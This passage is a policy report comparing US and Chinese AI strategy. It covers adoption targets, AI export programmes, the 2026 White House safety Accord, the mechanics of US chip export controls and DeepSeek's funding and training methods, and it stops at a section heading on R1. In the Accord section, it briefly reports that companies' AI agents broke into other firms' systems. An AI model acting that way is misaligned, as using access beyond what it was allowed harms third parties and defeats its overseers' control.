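China's "AI Plus" has the most ambitious published target for the use of AI in either country. The use of AI agents and "new-generation intelligent terminals" in six key sectors is to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). It is unclear whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices sold. If a new phone with a built-in assistant counts as an intelligent terminal, ordinary phone replacement would account for much of the increase. Officials can use the target to decide what to promote, but it would be a poor measure of how much AI changes production.

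AI adoption figures depend heavily on whether they count people or companies. China's official internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. In the US Census Bureau's business survey that summer, just under 10% of companies reported using AI to produce goods or services. These figures do not show that China was ahead, because the first includes anyone who has tried a chatbot and the second includes only firms that use AI in their operations.

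Chinese ministries turn the general aim into plans for each sector. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, in CSET's translation, calls for selecting 1,000 model enterprises for others to imitate. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's main economic planning agency) and the energy regulator have issued a similar document for energy, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). This approach has produced both real industries and waste in the past, since local officials gain from backing whatever Beijing favours. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst, warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the government's enthusiasm does not guarantee success.

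The White House also wants AI to be used more widely. In their action plan, its advisers identify "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI. They propose training for workers, common standards for industries such as healthcare, and test sites where companies can try AI under relaxed rules. The government can act most directly by buying AI itself. Its purchasing agency has negotiated access to commercial models for the whole civil service, and eight AI companies have agreements covering the military's classified networks. But federal auditors found that four agencies were not systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the purchases are improving services.

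### Exporting the technology

Trump's advisers want allies to buy a "full stack", meaning everything needed to run AI, from one group of American suppliers. The law firm Steptoe lists the parts as hardware such as chips and servers, data-preparation systems, models, security software, and services such as cloud computing and networking. The reasoning is that a country that builds on American chips and cloud services will find it expensive to switch later, and that a country that cannot get them will buy from China.

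Trump ordered the AI export programme in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Groups of companies could submit packages from April to June 2026, and in July the department announced 78 applications in its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). Packages that pass an interagency review get official backing, and two federal finance agencies can offer loans, insurance or cover against political risk. By 27 August the department had not publicly named a selected package, and the Wilson Center found no financing commitment tied to one. American companies sell plenty of chips and cloud services abroad without the programme, and it is still unknown whether the programme adds to those sales.

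The United States has moved faster on AI diplomacy than on finance. At a summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already told a summit in India that the United States rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A buyer of the full American AI stack would own its data centre but still depend on American suppliers for new chips and updates.

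China's government presents itself as a supporter of international institutions. In July 2025 it published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China's most successful AI export so far is probably its open-weight models, which foreign users can use for free. The US and Chinese governments both officially encourage open-weight models, although China is also drafting limits on exports of some AI technology.

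### Control over the companies

The United States removed AI rules in early 2025 and added voluntary ones during much of 2026. In May 2026, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on government review of new frontier models because he disliked the draft. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). The version he signed in June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and companies can choose whether to take part.

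On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The signatory companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They promised to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, to prevent unintended access to other systems, and to have independent board members oversee these measures. Amazon, which released its Ergo model two months later, did not sign.

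The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board should also meet by then to review compliance, though The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies promised only to "aim" for this.

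The deadlines can show whether a company has hired an auditor, but very little about whether its models are safe. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, the audits use the companies' own standards, and each company chooses and pays its auditor. Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, but they are subject to public accounting rules and legal liability. The Accord has no penalties, so Trump's description of it as "morally binding" is fair. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". It may still have some effect, since a company that misses a public deadline gives Congress a reason to legislate, and the text mentions possible future laws.

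The US administration is trying to stop states from regulating AI more strictly. It has set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and has asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them.

Since August 2023, binding rules in China have required companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. The rules also ban content that threatens state power or national unity. They exempt research and internal business use, which leaves companies fairly free to train what they like. The draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan called for "orderly" development and further refinement of the regulations but gave no details, according to The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

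The government also presses companies to buy Chinese chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only domestic chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and the government did not publish the instructions, so their scope is uncertain. If the reports are accurate, the government is asking developers to accept worse equipment now so that Chinese chipmakers have customers and can improve, although a developer trying to catch up with OpenAI might reasonably prefer to use better foreign chips.

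The US government has also intervened forcefully. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and in June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most capable models. It tends to intervene in particular cases, while the Chinese government has standing rules and supplements them with private instructions.

### Superintelligence against diffusion

Many commentators say the United States is trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), while China wants to spread useful AI through its factories and offices. If they are right, the two countries are not really competing for the same thing, and a seven-month Chinese lag at the frontier matters less than it seems.

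Much of Chinese policy emphasises using AI across the economy. The "AI Plus" plan sets numerical targets for AI use. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists industry and the "real economy" as the subject of the first main part after the introductory chapters, and that part opens with a chapter on upgrading traditional industries. Kreab sees China moving away from judging success mainly by self-sufficiency in chips and towards deploying AI across the economy. In the United States, Meta named its main AI group Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and OpenAI has long said it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

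The contrast is weaker between the two governments, because the American evidence comes from companies while the Chinese evidence comes from the state. The American action plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, attributes growth, jobs and scientific progress "ultimately" to the uses of technology, an emphasis also consistent with Chinese planning. The title of the September Accord does not support the contrast either. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so the term now includes ordinary applications such as a chatbot that helps people find a government form.

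China's leaders have shown interest in more than diffusion. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, and Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it the next month. The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either human-level AI or AI with many uses, such as a language model, so these texts are weaker evidence than they look in translation. The promise of "extraordinary measures" is clearer evidence, because a government content to use technology invented elsewhere would not need them.

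The contrast between the two countries is also weaker at the company level. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the eventual aim. The speech is limited evidence because Wu was addressing customers and investors, who like ambition. Moonshot's decision to train a model with 3 trillion weights is better evidence, since it was expensive and makes little sense for a company interested only in simple factory software. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, is more sceptical. He said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and has urged developers to build more applications.

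Money is the strongest remaining evidence that the two countries' strategies differ, because American companies can afford to invest far more in frontier AI. But even their spending cannot be tied to a single purpose, since the same data centre can train a new model one month and run existing ones for customers the next. Companies in neither country publish how they divide their chips between training and serving customers.

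It is also unclear what China's government would choose if its companies had all the chips they wanted. Emphasising cheap and widespread use makes sense for a country short of computing power, whatever its ultimate ambitions. But the shortage cannot fully explain this emphasis, because the 2017 plan already aimed for AI-related industries worth ten times as much as the core AI industry, five years before the United States restricted chip exports to China.

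## How US export controls on chips work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department its authority over commercial exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and has revised the parts on AI chips many times since October 2022. The first version covered individual fast chips. The newest version, in force since 19 November 2026, also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

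### From a chip to a licence

A server maker in Taiwan that wants to sell an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, to a buyer in Shanghai needs an American licence, even though TSMC made the chip in Taiwan and it might never enter the United States. This requirement comes from the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. For AI hardware, the rule covers a chip above certain performance limits if it is the direct product of listed US software or technology, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. TSMC's factories use machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most chip designers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, which are also American. Practically every advanced chip factory depends on at least some of these five companies.

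The rule can also apply to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating US law, because Huawei had probably relied on American software or equipment without the necessary licence.

The seller next classifies the product. The Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a code, such as 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Sellers usually work out the code themselves by comparing the product's specifications with the list.

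The code and the destination together determine whether the seller needs a licence. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and usually applies the same rules to Macau.

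A sale to a permitted country may still need a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. The Entity List names companies that cannot receive most American goods without a licence. For AI chips, BIS also considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, so a Chinese company's branch in Germany counts as Chinese. End-use controls apply when the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited use, such as work on weapons of mass destruction. Knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by declining to ask.

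The seller then applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments. Depending on the kind of application, the regulations presume approval unless the government finds a reason to refuse, presume denial unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, or require a case-by-case review with no default. A presumption of denial has much the same effect as a ban when the buyer is an ordinary Chinese AI developer, though it is not formally one. It also lets the government change what it permits without rewriting the list of controlled chips, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

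### Measuring a chip

The October 2022 rules required an export licence for any chip that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rules included the limit on data exchange because a large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which spend much of their time sending results to one another.

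BIS later named the speed measure total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast and the result is the same. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, but the formula ignores those.

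The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which also works out to about 15,800 each.

The A100 reached both limits, with a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then sold a version in China called the A800, which was the same chip with the connection cut to 400 gigabytes a second. It also cut the connection speed of the H100 to make the H800 for China, but kept the full TPP of 15,800. For work that fits on a few chips, the H800 was about as good as the H100.

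| Chip | TPP | TPP per mm² | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence needed for China since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
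| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | October 2023 |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed, and the A800 and H800 immediately needed licences because of their TPP alone. Removing that limit created a different problem, since a designer could split one powerful processor into several small ones that each scored below 4,800. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Data-centre chips have needed a licence since then if they meet any of these conditions:

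- a TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density
- a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP from 1,600 to 2,400 and a density of 3.2 or more

For some chips in the two lower bands, exporters could notify BIS and wait for an answer instead of making a full application.

The density limit makes it expensive to stay just under 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 1.6, but current lithography machines can print a single piece of only about 860 square millimetres. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified the controls by citing weapons development and high-tech surveillance, and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. That aim may explain why the limits still allowed slower chips.

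Nvidia designed three new products for China, each just below a different limit. The H20 does 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for its band. The L20 has a higher density of 3.14, still under 3.2. The L2 is denser again, but it escaped control because its TPP is 1,544, below the lowest limit of 1,600. The rules also affected the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. It has a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia replaced it in China with a version that has a TPP of about 4,700.

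The H20 also showed a weakness in TPP as a measure. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. When a chip serves only a few users at once, reading the weights from memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 is therefore poor for training but can beat the H100 at some kinds of inference. Because the old limit on connection speed was gone, Nvidia could also let the H20 exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, the same rate as the H100.

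### Memory, factories and worldwide quotas

China can also make AI chips itself, and the controls have covered chipmaking machines since October 2022. When BIS revised the chip limits a year later, it issued a separate rule on these machines and put more companies on the Entity List, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*. BIS went further in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), part of a package that added 24 kinds of manufacturing equipment to the controls and about 140 companies to the Entity List. The package also extended US authority over machines built abroad with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls, received exemptions from much of that extension.

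The December package also controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of the memory's area. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, supplies about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or almost 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The control applied only to memory sold separately, so Samsung could no longer freely supply HBM to a Chinese company designing its own AI chip, but Nvidia could still ship an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM already attached.

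Earlier US chip controls were aimed mainly at China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Eighteen close partners, including France and Canada, would have been largely exempt. Most other countries would have had a quota, which Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, per country for 2025 to 2027. A government could have doubled its country's quota by making security commitments to Washington.

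The quota of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s, and the doubled quota about 100,000. In 2024 xAI put 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in Memphis, so the rule would have allowed most countries less computing power over three years than one American company had at one site. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP, would not have counted toward the quota. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the exceptions as a way to ease exports to destinations that raise no security concerns. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models.

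Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal the text. The rule had rewritten the paragraph on companies with Chinese parents, so exporters could argue that BIS had suspended the parent-company test as well. BIS rejected that reading in guidance about a year later. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the test predated the Diffusion Rule and had therefore stayed in force. It is unclear how many chips exporters sold to Chinese subsidiaries abroad in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese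 Firms*.

### Selling the H20 and H200 under licence

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two, neither of which TPP measures. Sales stopped, but in July the administration said it would grant licences. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of these chips in China.

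The legal basis for this payment was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application. That month, Nvidia told its shareholders that the government expected at least 15% but had not published any regulation requiring it.

The government drew up the terms for the H200 more carefully. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with faster memory, so its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the licensing terms on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both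 limits easily, while AMD's MI325X only just meets them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

An applicant must meet several conditions to get this more favourable review. The law firm Pillsbury explains that a US laboratory not controlled by any company from a D:5 country or Macau must test a sample from each batch. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must also have physical security and procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

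The testing condition also allowed the government to collect its share. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a data-centre contractor's summary, gives that share as a 25% tariff. A tariff is a tax on imports, and chips made in Taiwan become imports when they enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The government thus avoids openly taxing exports, although the effect on Nvidia is similar.

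From 2022 to 2024, BIS tried to keep Chinese companies below a fixed level of computing power per chip. The January policy instead lets them buy the H200, a much better chip than those limits allowed, though not the newest, in quantities tied to American sales. Chinese companies may not have bought many, since their own government had discouraged such purchases.

### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not legally buy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that no goods or software changed hands. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, the Remote Access Security Act, by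 369 votes to 22, according to Introl.

BIS closed much of the gap by regulation. On 16 November it released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), an interim final rule that took effect three days later, before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

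The rule uses an end-use control on chips and does not classify renting out computing power as an export. A company needs a licence to export a covered chip, or to move or transfer it abroad, if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located. Johnson describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries themselves, but its main targets are in fact third-country data centres with Chinese customers.

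Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 16 bits, that is 750,000 trillion operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in a well-run training job. At that rate, pre-training a model like Mistral Large 4, which took a roughly estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would take about 230 days. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶, would take over 50 years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve both times, because chips process shorter numbers faster and TPP doesn't count that extra speed. The threshold therefore allows experiments and the training of medium-sized models, but rules out training at the frontier.

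A customer might try to stay under the threshold by renting chips at several sites. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Ten separate sites with 700 H100s each would apparently not count as linked. They would be awkward for one large training run, which needs fast connections between all the chips, but they would work well enough for inference, since each customer's request can go to a different site. So the control probably limits training more than inference.

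It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing power of all its Chinese customers. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese parent, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would be under the threshold if counted separately but over it if counted together, so a cautious operator would count them together.

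Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, are exempt. BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat". ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, could rent thousands of chips in a third country to rank videos. If it trained a large language model on them, its supplier would need a licence. The same chips can do both jobs, and an operator that rents out whole machines often cannot see which program a customer is running. The exemption will be hard to enforce unless operators demand more information than they usually do.

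The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and US policymakers are examining whether chips sold to Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, ended up in China. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption fits the administration's wish to sell complete American systems abroad, although BIS justifies it only on security grounds.

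The rule also covers chip factories. A Chinese designer could set up a company in a third country and order AI chips from TSMC through it. To prevent this, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made factories presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. A later BIS notice (2026) summarised three ways to overcome the presumption, which depend on approved designers, authorised designers and approved packaging companies. For example, a packaging company could confirm that a chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The November rule removes some of these options if the designer or its parent company is in a place to which AI chip exports need a licence. Singapore and Malaysia are now such places, so honest designers there may also find it harder to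 get chips made.

Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the extension of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination. This helps BIS apply the new control to a chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States.

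### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company orders 2,000 H100s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. It plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Singapore company wholly owned by an AI laboratory in China.

In 2024 this arrangement would have been legal without a licence, because Malaysia was not a restricted destination, the buyer had no Chinese parent and renting out the chips did not count as an export. If the Singapore company had bought the 1,000 chips itself and put them in the same building, the seller would have needed a licence and would probably have been refused, even though the Chinese laboratory would have had the same use of the chips.

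Now the seller needs a licence for two independent reasons. First, the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not American. Second, the Singapore company has a parent in China, and its 1,000 chips add up to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Splitting those chips between two linked sites would not help, and neither would using a reseller, because the rule covers indirect access. The seller would still need a licence if the customer rented only 700 chips (11.1 million TPP), which would remove the second reason, or if the data centre belonged to an American company, which would remove the first.

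An operator might tell its supplier that it has only Malaysian customers, then sign a contract with the Singapore company six months after the chips are delivered. The supplier would have done nothing wrong unless it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, that the contract was coming. But the operator would need a licence for the change of use, even though it is a foreign company and already has the chips.

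If the operator was already renting out the 1,000 chips before the rule appeared, it has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", which means BIS could cut off its supply of new chips. BIS may have chosen this threat because the earlier opinions had told operators that such rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of past arrangements "contestable". But whatever a court decided, losing access to Nvidia chips would be a serious penalty for an operator that has to replace its chips every few years.

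Two variations would be harder for BIS to control. If the Chinese laboratory moved its headquarters to Singapore and no longer had a parent company in China, the test would on its face stop applying, even if the founders and most of the engineers stayed the same. BIS could still challenge a move that existed only on paper, because it expects sellers and data centres to investigate direct and indirect control. If the laboratory instead rented its 1,000 chips in Virginia, the new control would apparently not apply, because no chip would leave the United States or change hands abroad.

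## DeepSeek: building strong models with restricted chips

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which uses computer models to trade Chinese shares. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted that chip in October 2022. Few start-ups have started with so much hardware, or had an owner who put so little pressure on them to earn revenue. DeepSeek took no outside money for three years.

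That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion. Liang put in a controlling share himself, and Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top outside backers (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang also repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

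The second round, in October, brought in much more state money. State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan, compared with 2% in June, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. TMTPost puts the valuation at 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion). These figures come from unnamed sources. Company registration records confirm the names of many investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, but DeepSeek had not disclosed any details by 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

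Export controls limit how much compute a developer can use, and a developer can respond by getting more capability from each unit of compute. DeepSeek made its name this way, but it now wants more compute too. It doubled the target for its October funding round partway through, partly because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising, as The Information reported. Computing power was the main priority for the new money, and DeepSeek is reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

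### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, used all of its 405 billion weights on each of about 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 outperformed the other open-weight models then available. By these estimates, training V3 took less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama. The two runs used similar numbers of tokens, so nearly all of the difference came from using fewer weights per token.

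V3 can do this because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes. The router picks the experts that score highest for how well they suit the token, and their outputs are added up in proportion to their scores. One further expert processes every token. The router makes a new choice in each of these layers, so an expert is not simply a specialist in mathematics or French.

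A router tends to send most tokens to a few experts unless developers correct for it. The chips that hold those experts then fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training error, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only whether the router picks it. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty.

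Mixtures of experts predate DeepSeek's V3. Google used them for translation in 2020, and Mistral used them in its Mixtral model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

V3 also saves memory when it reads long texts. For each token, a language model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to find relevant earlier text when it processes later tokens. It stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. With V3's dimensions, an ordinary design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. V3 stores a compressed version with 512 numbers per token in each layer, plus 64 for the token's position. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 128,000-token document takes about 9 gigabytes instead of about 510. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.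 Most rivals shrink their caches in other ways, so V3's advantage over them is smaller than its advantage over the ordinary design.

To save time, DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which can represent only a narrow range of values. Developers normally scale a whole table of numbers to fit that range, so one unusually large number can push many of the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled small groups of numbers separately, so a large number affects only its own group. Its engineers also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. In one test this caused errors of nearly 2%, so they moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

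These methods would have helped on any chip, but the scheduling addressed a weakness specific to the H800, its slow links to other chips. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 chips in eight machines, and each token had to travel to its experts and back. The network between machines was even slower than the H800's reduced links within each machine. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

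DeepSeek's engineers allowed each token to go to at most four machines. A token crosses the slow network once for each machine and then reaches the right chips over the faster internal links. Their scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds text into both ends of a chain of chips, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while it sends or receives another. Nearly all communication therefore took place during calculation, but 20 of each chip's 132 processing units did nothing but move data.

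### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek's researchers calculated V3's training cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. They later did the same for R1, the reasoning model they built on V3.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
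| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

V3's 2.788 million chip-hours come to 57 days on 2,048 chips. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the pre-training time gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 35% of the H800's maximum speed at 16 bits, which is ordinary for a large training run, so the reported chip-hours are believable.

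But this is the price of one successful run, and it leaves out most of what a developer spends:

- **Research and failed runs.** DeepSeek explicitly excludes earlier experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The final run needed no restarts from an earlier point, but only after experiments such as the 8-bit trials, which used about a trillion tokens each.
- **Staff.** The R1 paper names well over a hundred people.
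- **Hardware.** At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, before networking, buildings and electricity.
- **Other models.** V3's post-training used outputs from an early model in the R1 series, and the V3 total does not include the cost of training that model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

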